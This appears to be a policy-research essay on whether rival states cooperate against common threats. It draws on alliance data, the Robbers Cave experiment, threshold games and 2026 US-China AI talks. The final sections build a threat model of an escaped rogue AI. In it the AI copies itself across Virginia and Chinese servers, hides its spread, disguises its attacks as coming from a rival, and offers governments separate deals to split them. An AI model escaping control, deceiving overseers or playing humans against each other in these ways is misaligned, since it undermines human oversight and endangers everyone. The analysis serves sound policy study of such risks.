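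Deciding to leave a war is different from deciding to enter one, because a government considering leaving knows how the war is going and has already suffered some of its losses. The enemy can also offer it something for leaving, as Germany tried in May 1945 when it proposed to surrender only in the west. The alliance against Germany had to survive almost four years of such temptations, so we could not infer how likely it was to last from even a perfect estimate of how often allies enter wars.

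### Is the enemy of my enemy my friend?

The realist school of international relations, which explains what states do mainly by power and security, holds that states ally against common enemies. Two states with the same enemy should therefore not fight each other. *What Is the Enemy of My Enemy?* (Maoz et al., 2007) tested this idea on relations between states from 1816 to 2001. It treated the world as a social network and compared each pair's indirect ties, such as a shared enemy, with how the two states treated each other.

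The study found many relationships that broke the rule. States with the same friends and enemies were unusually likely to be allies and enemies of each other at the same time. In 1969, for example, China and the Soviet Union were both hostile to the United States and still formally allied with each other, but their troops fought on their border. The study found such mixed relations more often between neighbours and between states of similar strength, and less often between democracies or countries that traded heavily with each other.

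This counts against the simplest hopeful argument, that a common enemy is enough to make rivals friends. But it does not show that a common enemy makes states fight. Neighbours tend to acquire the same enemies because they share a region, which also gives them borders and resources to fight over. They might have fought each other even more without the shared enemy.

The study also covers only shared enemies that are states, which leaves out threats such as a virus. And two states can share an enemy that neither takes very seriously, so the result may not apply to a danger as grave as Nazi Germany.

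### RAND's survey of 22 issues

All these datasets cover past events. RAND's *Vanishing Trade Space*, the first volume of the study that Cohen and colleagues summarised in 2023, instead examined where the United States could still cooperate with China and Russia.

The researchers took American objectives from official strategy documents and reworded some so that a rival could conceivably agree with them. "Preventing Russian aggression in the Baltics", for instance, became the broader issue of Baltic security. For each of 22 issues, they judged from public statements whether the rival's interests matched America's and rated how much the issue mattered to the rival. They then rated the potential for cooperation, drawing on official documents and research in English, Chinese and Russian. They had planned interviews in eight countries, but the pandemic stopped them after Israel and Jordan.

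| Potential for cooperation | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 issue | None |
| Medium | 6 | 11 |
| Low | 11 | 11 |
| Not applicable | 4 | None |

The ratings suggest that a shared goal is not enough for rivals to cooperate. The researchers judged that a rival's stated interests largely overlapped with America's in six cases, but they rated the potential for cooperation as low in three of them. China, for example, says that it wants to prevent a nuclear arms race but has been reluctant to join arms control talks.

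How much an issue mattered to China or Russia had no consistent effect on the potential for cooperation. China had a great deal at stake in five issues, including Taiwan and space, and the potential was low in four of them. For Russia, the potential was medium in six of its eight most important issues, partly because Russia and NATO both want to avoid an accidental war in Europe and can work on that while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The only high rating went to promoting global stability with China, an issue that mattered little to Beijing.

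Cohen and colleagues list eight obstacles to cooperation, including domestic critics, legal limits and disagreements over definitions. They consider distrust the hardest to overcome and think it is growing. They also doubt that success on one issue leads to cooperation on others, because joint work against pirates and terrorists had not yet done so.

These are experts' judgments, and a different team might have rated the same issues differently. The choice of issues also made gloomy results more likely. The list includes strengthening American alliances in Asia, which nobody would expect China to help with, but leaves out pandemics and artificial intelligence.

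A few of the ratings can now be compared with events. At least one was too hopeful, and another may have been too pessimistic. The researchers saw some room to work with Russia on Ukraine under the Minsk II ceasefire agreement, but Russia had launched its full-scale invasion a year before the summary came out. They also reported that experts doubted China's promises to stop sales of fentanyl abroad, but nine months later Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on stopping them.

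### What this means for the four cases

Only the war against Germany could appear in a count of alliance promises. The smallpox campaign, the terrorism warnings and COVAX involved no promise to fight, so the reliability estimates don't cover them.

Even for the war, the estimates help only a little. If allies before 1945 usually kept their promises, it is less surprising that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did so, and we have less need of a mortal threat to explain it. But the usual alliance was not between a communist state and two countries it expected to fight one day. To know whether this alliance did better than expected, we would need to know how often allied rivals kept their promises, and the published averages don't report that separately.

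The counts also leave out most of what made the wartime alliance difficult. They would record that the Soviet Union fought Germany to the end, but not that it refused to let American aircraft land on its territory after supplying Warsaw, or that the Americans hid the atomic bomb from the Soviets. They would also count Britain as having kept its promise to Poland in 1939, because it declared war and sent an army to France, though this did almost nothing to save the Poles.

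The findings of Maoz and his colleagues fit the four cases better. The wartime allies fought together while spying on each other, and the Soviet Union supplied smallpox vaccine while developing smallpox as a weapon. The study suggests that this mix of cooperation and hostility is common, so rivals that show signs of hostility may still cooperate, and may remain hostile while they do.

None of these studies measures how much each partner feared what the other would do with its gains, although that fear best explained what rivals withheld in the four cases. Historians can find evidence of it in telegrams and diaries, but a dataset would need a consistent way to score it across hundreds of relationships, including those in which the two sides never agreed to anything.

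## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a common threat

Experimenters can change one feature of a small-scale threat, keep everything else the same, and measure how much people contribute. Historians have no such control over past events, so they cannot rerun the Second World War with a weaker Germany to see whether the allies would have shared less.

### Two groups of boys at Robbers Cave

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team invited 22 boys to a camp in the mountains of Oklahoma, as Scientific American's *Revisiting Robbers Cave* recounts. The boys were about eleven, had not met before, and did not know they were in an experiment. Researchers posing as camp staff divided them into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and let each develop its own leaders and rules. The groups then competed in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. They were soon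 trading insults, fighting and raiding each other's cabins.

Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes two attempts to make peace between two groups of boys. Shared meals and films failed because the boys used them to abuse each other. The researchers then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film they wanted, and repair the only vehicle that could fetch food when everyone was hungry.

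The boys cooperated on each task, and the hostility gradually faded. During the conflict, 21 percent of one group's ratings of the other were of the harshest kind, such as "all of them are stinkers", and this fell to 1.5 percent after the joint tasks. In the other group it fell from 36.5 to 6 percent. The boys had chosen almost no friends from the opposing group, but afterwards such choices made up 23 percent of one group's total and 36 percent of the other's.

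Sherif had united hostile groups against a common enemy at an earlier camp in 1949, but he dropped the method because he thought it led to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". The Robbers Cave experiment may have included a common enemy anyway, since the staff blamed the water failure on "vandals", according to Age of the Sage.

The psychologist Gina Perry later searched Sherif's archives and interviewed some of the boys and staff. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) reports that a camp in 1953 had failed. The boys made friends before the researchers split them into teams, and resented the separation. When one team congratulated the other on its good sportsmanship, a researcher called them "soft". Staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one team would blame the other. One boy found a notebook full of observations, which confirmed a rumour that the adults wanted them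 to fight. A member of staff who objected to the interference told Perry that the researchers should only have watched the boys.

Sherif tried again in 1954, as his research money was running out. This time his assistant picked athletic boys, who seemed more likely to compete fiercely. The staff also manipulated the scores and let the Eagles win the tournament, because they feared the Eagles would go home if they lost. Sherif based his published conclusions on the 1949 and 1954 camps and left out the failed one.

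Perry's findings mainly weaken the claim that groups turn hostile as soon as they compete. They weaken the peacemaking result less, because the boys' hostility was real even if adults had encouraged it. But that result comes from a single pair of groups, and Sherif had no second pair that spent the same days without joint tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded by itself once the adults stopped encouraging it. The hostility was also only days old, and neither group had to worry about what the other would do after camp.

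### Paying to avoid a loss

Later experimenters replaced camps with games played for money. In 2008 the German biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, all six risked losing it. The researchers set that risk at 90, 50 or 10 percent, with ten groups at each level.

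A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. The table compares this with what a player could expect to keep by paying nothing in a group that failed.

| Risk of losing everything | Average kept after paying nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | None |

At a risk of 10 percent, the groups were right not to reach the target, because reaching it would have cost them more than they could expect to lose by failing. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half the groups fell short even though every player would have gained from success.

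*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that even a minimal form of communication improved outcomes in a similar game, with groups of 3, 7 and 11. Repeated play under high risk also helps. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, people played one round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. A higher risk led to stronger expectations that everyone should contribute, and these expectations held up better when the risk later changed.

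### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players don't know this. Ten players each had €11 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15.

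Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. A fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. If the other nine players have bought theirs, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have returned, but causes a loss of €15. Each player should therefore pay if the others will, which makes this a coordination problem, as in a weakest-link task.

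If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 140 to 160, with equal probability, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets €0.80 for a chip that costs €1, and so is better off not buying it. But the chip is also worth €0.80 to each of the other nine, or €8 to the whole group. Players again have an incentive to free ride, although the disaster is as bad as before and the average threshold is the same.

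If the range is only 145 to 155, each chip reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50, more than the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip, so buying makes sense again. The benefit equals the cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide, because €15 divided by 15.8 is €0.95.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran five versions of the game with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, using ten groups per version. Players could make nonbinding pledges before buying.

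| Threshold | What theory predicts | Result | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Success | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | Success | 4 groups were safe, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | Failure | No group avoided the loss | 55% |
| 135–165 | Failure | No group avoided the loss | 46% |
| 100–200 | Failure | One group reduced the risk slightly | 18% |

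All these players were students at one university, so the last three rows are unlikely to have included more dishonest people by chance. Players in those rows broke their promises more often because the game gave them more reason to. Likewise, when a rival breaks its word, a government may learn more about the rival's situation than about its character.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less harm to cooperation. In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that it had no effect. Players still knew how many chips they needed, and an uncertain loss gave them about as much reason to buy as a certain loss of the same average size. For rivals, this suggests that disagreement over how bad a catastrophe would be may matter less than uncertainty about how much effort would prevent it.

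Governments rarely know even how likely each possible threshold is. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments gave players these probabilities. When it withheld them, groups did worse still.

### Can a late warning help?

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups made only one round of purchases, and their uncertainty never changed. Real governments can watch each other over time and may learn more as the danger approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore used Milinski's ten-round game. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university, put them in groups of six, and gave each player $40. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

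Some groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120. The rest knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of those groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What players knew in the second half | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 (no warning) | $101 | 42% |
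| $84–156 (vague warning) | $109 | 38% |
| $108–132 (precise warning) | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning had no effect, while the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half. With only ten groups in each version, though, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Groups with the precise warning also tended to aim for the middle of the range. A group would have been completely safe if each player had given $22 instead of $20, but only two of the ten groups gave enough.

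These results are somewhat more hopeful than Barrett and Dannenberg's, since groups with no warning still had a 42 percent chance. Hurlstone and colleagues think repeated play may soften the effect of uncertainty, but they caution that the two games differ in other ways. They also cite evidence that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

### The common-enemy effect

In these games the threat is a rule written by the experimenter. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews a wider range of work on the idea that a common enemy, whether nature, a person or a group, increases cooperation. In one line of theory, a threat makes each player's help more critical, as happens near a known threshold, where one missing chip can ruin everyone. In a second, people who face an enemy together begin to see themselves as one group. A third treats the effect as coalition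 formation.

If a common enemy makes rivals cooperate by changing how they feel about each other, some goodwill might survive its defeat. But if they cooperate because each side's help is critical, cooperation should end when the threat does, as it did between the wartime allies.

An intelligent enemy may affect cooperation differently from a flood or a virus. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, model players who must decide whether to defend themselves. In their model, an intelligent attacker changes the players' behaviour only if it can see who is undefended and can choose its target. Free riding then invites attack, which under some conditions makes joint defence more likely.

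SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, says that many studies since Sherif's have found that hostile groups become friendlier when they face a common enemy. It also recounts that at the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it. Gorbachev was puzzled but said yes. He had little reason to refuse, since the question was hypothetical.

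### Exaggerating the threat

If danger makes people cooperate, someone who benefits from their cooperation has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Barclay and Benard (2013) tested this in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* with 66 people at Cornell University, in groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, one player received 80 "lab dollars" and the other two received 50 each. Players could give money to a group fund, which grew by half before being shared equally. Each dollar given also reduced the risk of a disaster by half a percentage point, and a disaster wiped out everyone's earnings for that round and the one before.

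The player with 80 dollars was the leader, but one of the other two took over if together they kept more money than the leader did. Giving a dollar to the group therefore left a player with one dollar less for this contest.

Nobody saw the true risk. The computer announced a figure that any player could secretly push up or down by five percentage points for each dollar spent. Players overwhelmingly pushed it up, with leaders spending an average of 2 dollars a round and the others about 0.45. The leader's 2 dollars raised the announced risk by 10 points, which led the other two to give about 3.10 dollars more between them. The leader got back only half of that extra money from the fund, so the leader benefited mainly from weaker challengers and a slightly safer group.

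Players who gave less to the group tended to exaggerate more, and the exaggeration did not significantly improve the group's results. Both findings count against seeing it as a white lie to help the group survive.

All the players knew from the rules that others might be inflating the figure, yet they still gave more when it rose. Rival governments are unlikely to be so trusting. Putin dismissed the American warnings before the Crocus City Hall attack as blackmail, although the danger was real. Governments do have some reason to be suspicious, because the players in the experiment with the most to lose from competition exaggerated most.

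### From students to states

The success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often rival governments would cooperate, and "8 of 10 groups" does not mean an 80 percent chance. A player in Magdeburg could lose €15, and a separate fund of €20 ensured that nobody lost their own money. People may take risks with €15 that they would not take with their country. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, particularly where they match a calculation that would also apply to larger sums.

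The players in the money games were also anonymous strangers with no old grievances, and in most games they started as equals, unlike states. In a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and others, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, three of the six players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When all six could choose what to pay, the three who had paid nothing, and so were richer, still gave much less. Allowing pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference.

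States also act through leaders who answer to people at home. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 people into six "countries" of three and had them play for the whole group's survival. Selfish representatives tended to win election. They gave less than their share, and fairer players covered the shortfall. The groups could therefore succeed, but the selfish countries gained most.

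Secrecy is almost entirely missing from these experiments. In the threshold games, players saw what everyone had contributed, and buying a chip revealed nothing that another player could exploit. The games therefore provide no evidence on whether Britain should have shown Stalin its codebreaking methods.

Most of the games also leave out the fear that a partner will be stronger later, because a player cannot use leftover money to attack anyone. Barclay and Benard come closest to including it. In a second study, 96 people played the game both with the contest for the top position and with that position reassigned at random. Players gave 50 percent of their money to the group without the contest and 38 percent with it, and disaster struck in 15 percent of rounds without it and 24 percent with it. The threat was equally serious in both versions, but in the contest version, helping the group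 weakened a player against the other members. The loser received 30 lab dollars (about three US dollars) less in the next round and could win the position back later.

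## How far the cases apply to a rogue AI

Unlike the players in Barclay and Benard's game, governments competing over AI may not expect a second chance. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). About two weeks later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

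### The talks of 2026

AI was on the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a protocol to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the delegations signed nothing.

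On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could affect national security to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later with an agreement on a regular AI dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments did not explain which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. They also used different terms for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text in Xinhua's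 *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI". According to the same text, the two leaders also recalled that their countries "fought side by side" in the Second World War. America's ally then was Chiang Kai-shek's government, which Xi's party overthrew in 1949.

According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Bessent was still planning in early October to propose a notification process. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He gave no starting date for the alert channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

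Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

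So far the two governments have agreed to warn each other, the kind of cooperation rivals have found easiest to keep up. Neither has given up anything valuable. BigGo Finance notes that the United States tightened its chip export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, so the agreement shows that the two can discuss a shared danger while competing hard. It doesn't show that either would use the channel to report an embarrassing accident.

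### Six features of a rogue AI

A rogue AI could have six features that affect whether rivals help each other. The table shows which of the four main cases had each one.

| Feature | War against Germany | Smallpox | Terrorism | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may start in one rival's laboratory | No | No | No | Possibly |
| It may act faster than governments can confer | No | No | Sometimes | No |
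| Governments may dispute the danger until late | In 1939 | No | Often | Briefly |
| Fighting it may expose secrets | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Mainly about its origin |
| A government may want it for itself | Its scientists and weapons | As a weapon | Some armed groups | No |
| It may offer one side a separate peace | Yes | No | To some governments | No |

The war against Germany is the closest match overall, because Germany could bargain and had things the allies wanted to capture. But it lacks the first two features, which would matter most in the first hours of an escape.

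### Admitting an accident

The Soviet Union and the United States could discuss smallpox without either admitting fault. A rogue AI would probably come from an American or Chinese developer, so the first government to learn that it had escaped might have to report a failure by one of its own companies. The nearest precedent, the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, is discouraging because China withheld information that might have shown it was to blame.

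The CIA's warnings to Russia are a poor guide to how governments would report AI incidents, because the warnings concerned other people's crimes. As Bessent describes the new channel, each country would report serious incidents involving its own models. A government that reported one promptly might face demands for compensation, or give its rival an argument for restricting the reporting country's AI companies abroad.

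Silence about a rogue AI might not last long, though. Zhang Yongzhen's team published the coronavirus sequence, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. A worried engineer at an AI company could also go public before officials had agreed on what to say.

The system might also come from outside both governments' laboratories. Anyone can download and modify many Chinese models, which Bessent described on *The Axios Show* as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and lacking guardrails. If criminals turned one into a rogue AI, Washington and Beijing could both blame the criminals. The case would then look more like terrorism, where rivals have been more willing to warn each other. But the United States might still blame China for letting such models spread.

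### Hours instead of months

Joint action in the earlier cases took months or years to arrange. The first British convoy reached Russia relatively quickly, ten weeks after the German invasion. China, India and Japan needed more than three years from the surge in Somali piracy to agree on a convoy timetable. In Syria, Russia and the United States spent two months turning Kerry's plan into an agreement, which they abandoned less than a month later.

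Some responses were much faster. Churchill promised to help the Soviet Union on the evening of the invasion, and the day after the American warning, the FSB announced that it had stopped an attack on a Moscow synagogue. In both cases a single government acted without having to settle terms first.

Nobody knows how quickly an escaped AI would spread. One that copied itself openly over the internet might reach several countries in hours, while one trying to avoid notice might take weeks. In a fast escape, each government would have to decide, before it could see what the other was doing, whether to shut down its own data centres. The visible, gradual contributions that helped some laboratory groups would then be impossible.

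Anything the two countries need in the first hours must therefore exist beforehand, like the communication line that kept American and Russian aircraft apart over Syria. That line stayed open after talks on the joint centre ended. China, however, suspended defence contacts with the United States in August 2022. In the following months it "refused, cancelled, or ignored" senior-level dialogues, in the Pentagon's words, and then traded their resumption as a concession, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). An AI channel would be of little use if it closed whenever relations got worse, since an AI's escape during a quarrel over Taiwan would be especially easy to mistake for an attack.

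### Disagreeing about the danger

Bessent told Axios that his talks with China's He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents. But Brown says Beijing also worries that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information. The American and Chinese governments may therefore mean different things when they talk about the risks of AI.

Governments find it easier to take a danger seriously when it affects them directly. Brown reports Bessent's claim that China began to take the risks more seriously after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Bessent had an interest in presenting China as coming to agree with him, which is a reason for some caution about his claim.

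Accepting that an AI could escape is much easier than agreeing that a particular one has. Putin knew that Islamic State was dangerous and still described the specific warnings before the Crocus attack as blackmail. Responding to a warning about a rogue AI would take more than extra police, since China might have to switch off data centres that its economy and armed forces depend on. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the Americans had invented the threat to make them do it.

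A rogue AI might also be able to prolong the argument. It could make its attack on a Chinese network look American, whereas smallpox produced the same rash in every country. The players in RAND's exercise had to settle whom to blame before they could agree on a response. Even governments that agreed on the culprit might not know how many servers they had to shut down. That kind of uncertainty about a threshold caused cooperation to collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

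### Secrets and what rivals could share

To hunt for an escaped AI, each country might have to reveal how its own models work, which networks it watches and where those networks are weak. The Second World War and counterterrorism offer better precedents for this than smallpox does.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes four ways even joint safety research could harm a participant. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, as happened when training models on people's ratings of their answers made them both safer and more capable. It could help a rival catch up. It could reveal state secrets, for example when researchers test whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons. And it could let a hostile partner plant a backdoor in software the two sides built together.

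The paper compares four areas of research and finds that two may suit rivals particularly well. These are verification, meaning ways for one country to check what another says about its AI, and shared protocols, or agreed procedures. Verification has a Cold War precedent, since American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. The paper assesses which work is safe to share, but it does not measure how much good the research would do, so it does not show which work would matter most in an emergency.

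It also describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Each side was safer if the other's bombs could not go off by mistake. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

In 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his finding that rivals can share simple safety technologies by passing on information, but complex ones need engineers from both sides to work together closely. Such close work requires a high degree of trust because it risks exposing secrets.

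If the same holds for AI, rivals could share a list of warning signs far more easily than they could share software that finds and disables an advanced system, but they would probably need the software more. Research on verification could still help, but only if the rivals did it years before an AI escaped.

The United States and China would have some existing research cooperation to build on. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also supplied more foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety than any other country, though most of that work has no foreign co-author.

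### An enemy worth capturing

Competition for German scientists started before Germany surrendered but did not slow the fighting much. Trying to capture a rogue AI could interfere more directly with stopping it. Officials who found a copy on their servers would have to choose between erasing it and isolating it for study, and a more capable system would be more tempting to keep.

Unlike an engineer, an AI can work in two countries at once, so the rivals would not have to fight over a single copy. But each would want to be the only one with it. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that this might be hard to achieve. Soviet spies got through the security around the atomic bomb, and Ord expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way.

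The Soviet smallpox programme is the most worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union was developing the virus as a weapon while the joint campaign against it was under way. Smallpox had little commercial value and most governments had no use for it, but the United States and China both expect advanced AI to bring them wealth and military power. Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. These positions make it hard to believe that either government would simply destroy a system more capable than its own.

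### A separate peace with an AI

Germany was the only enemy in the four main cases that could offer a great power half a continent. The wartime allies feared that one of them would make a separate peace, and countries facing a rogue AI would have much the same fear if the AI could negotiate, as in Gloor's scenario, where copies of the AI promise to help foreign governments.

The weakest-link example from the economic models shows when such an offer would tempt a state. Each state must contribute 20 to contain the threat, and each loses 100 if either fails to contribute. Suppose the AI promises to spare one state if that state does nothing. The state loses nothing if the AI keeps its word and 100 if it doesn't.

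If a state is certain its rival will contribute, it can expect to lose 20 by cooperating, so it should accept the AI's offer only if it thinks the AI is more than 80 percent likely to keep its word. If the rival is only 50 percent likely to contribute, the expected loss from cooperating rises to 20 + 50 = 70, and the state should accept if it thinks the AI is more than 30 percent likely to keep its word. In general, a state that cares only about its own losses should accept when *q* is greater than *p* − 0.2, where *p* is the chance that the rival contributes and *q* is the chance that the AI keeps its word.

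An AI could therefore gain as much by making the rivals doubt each other as by making itself look honest. Hitler benefited from such doubt in 1939, when Stalin had so little faith in Britain and France that he could sign a pact with Hitler without trusting him.

Governments have reasons to refuse a deal with a rogue AI. Officials in Washington and Beijing know that Stalin's pact with Hitler ended in an invasion. Stalin could at least watch the German army stop at the agreed line in Poland, whereas a government might have no way to check what an AI was preparing, or to punish it for breaking its word. But an AI could deliver its side of the deal first, perhaps by handing over secrets stolen from the rival. It could also make offers to both governments at once, or go around them and approach a general or a company, while the wartime allies had to worry about only one set of secret talks at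 a time.

### Are historical analogies any use?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology, along with the objections to doing so. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its risks.

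Several of these objections apply to the cases here too. Roosevelt controlled the trucks and bombers he offered Stalin, but in an AI emergency, a company might know more about the escaped system than its government. Bessent told Axios that American reviews of new models were still voluntary. The seven coalitions on MIRI's list also all fought human enemies, who needed food, sleep and time to move.

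The choice of analogy can also determine in advance which policy people favor. Those who compare AI to nuclear missiles tend to propose a hotline, while those who compare it to a pathogen, as Yang does, are likely to think of disease surveillance, and both groups can cite a historical success.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are very different. It may give people words for a strategic problem, make an ambitious proposal seem less absurd, or warn them about a plan that is likely to fail. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is also useful. This is a fair defence of using history to raise questions, but it gives less support to forecasts, which depend on the two cases being alike in the ways that matter.

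One warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But both superpowers later backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If that reading is right, China is unlikely to accept rules for AI that preserve an American lead.

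Another reviewed work, by Zaidi and Dafoe, is a little more encouraging. They describe 1944 to 1951 as a time when the shock of the atomic bomb led serious people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. An AI escape might similarly make governments willing to do things they would refuse today. But the postwar discussions went on for years and did not prevent an arms race.

### An escaped system in both countries

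Suppose a model built by an American company has copied itself onto rented servers in Virginia and in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres. The company finds out first and tells the US government. Neither country can get rid of the system alone, because a copy that survives in one could spread back to the other, so removing it is a weakest-link task. Over the next few days the two governments make five requests of each other.

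| Request | What we should expect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warn us | A warning, but late and incomplete | Moderate |
| Share data that identify the system | Simple identifiers without the raw material | Moderate |
| Lend us defensive tools | Ordinary tools at most | Fairly high |
| Admit our inspectors | Refusal | High |
| Forgo any advantage afterwards | A promise that nobody can check | High |

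The ratings describe how well the past cases agree with each other, so they are not probabilities. All five would be less certain if the AI were far more capable than people, since no rivals have ever faced such an enemy.

**Warn us.** Washington would have good reason to warn Beijing, because it would need the servers in Guizhou shut down. It warned Russia and Iran about attacks when it had much less to gain, but it was not to blame for those attacks. Before warning Beijing of an escape, American officials would want to know how bad it was, whether the company could fix it quietly, and who would get the blame. In a fast escape, a delay of two days might be as bad as no warning. If the system were already attacking Chinese networks, Beijing might discover the attack before the warning came and think the United States was behind it. A working channel, with agreed rules on what to report, would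 probably change this answer more than it would change any of the others.

The United States could **share data that identify the system**, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files and the internet addresses it had contacted. This is close to what the CIA told Russia and what Churchill told Stalin, and it reveals little about American models. However, a fingerprint stops matching if the system changes its files even slightly. To recognise an altered copy, Chinese engineers might need the model itself or detailed records of its behaviour. The FSB held back its recordings of Tamerlan Tsarnaev even after the FBI asked for more information, and those recordings were far less valuable than a leading AI model.

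**Lending defensive tools.** The trucks that Roosevelt sent Stalin threatened the United States only indirectly. A program that finds weaknesses in a hostile AI's defences could probably find them in American systems too, so lending it to China would be more like sharing the atomic bomb. China might not want the program. It would have to run American software in its data centres, with no time to check for hidden access, and it turned down American vaccines in 2022, when accepting them would have risked mostly its pride. Ordinary software patches that both countries' companies already use would be easier to offer and to accept.

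The Americans would want to check that the servers in Guizhou were free of the AI, and the Chinese would want the same assurance about Virginia. The closest comparisons are the Americans at Poltava, whom SMERSH treated almost as enemy agents, and the foreign scientists in Wuhan who struggled to get raw data. Smallpox is a weaker comparison because the scientists who confirmed its end never had to enter Soviet weapons laboratories. A data centre may hold military and commercial secrets unrelated to the escape, so both governments would probably shut down their own servers and ask the other to trust that they had done so. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* would call this coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work together.

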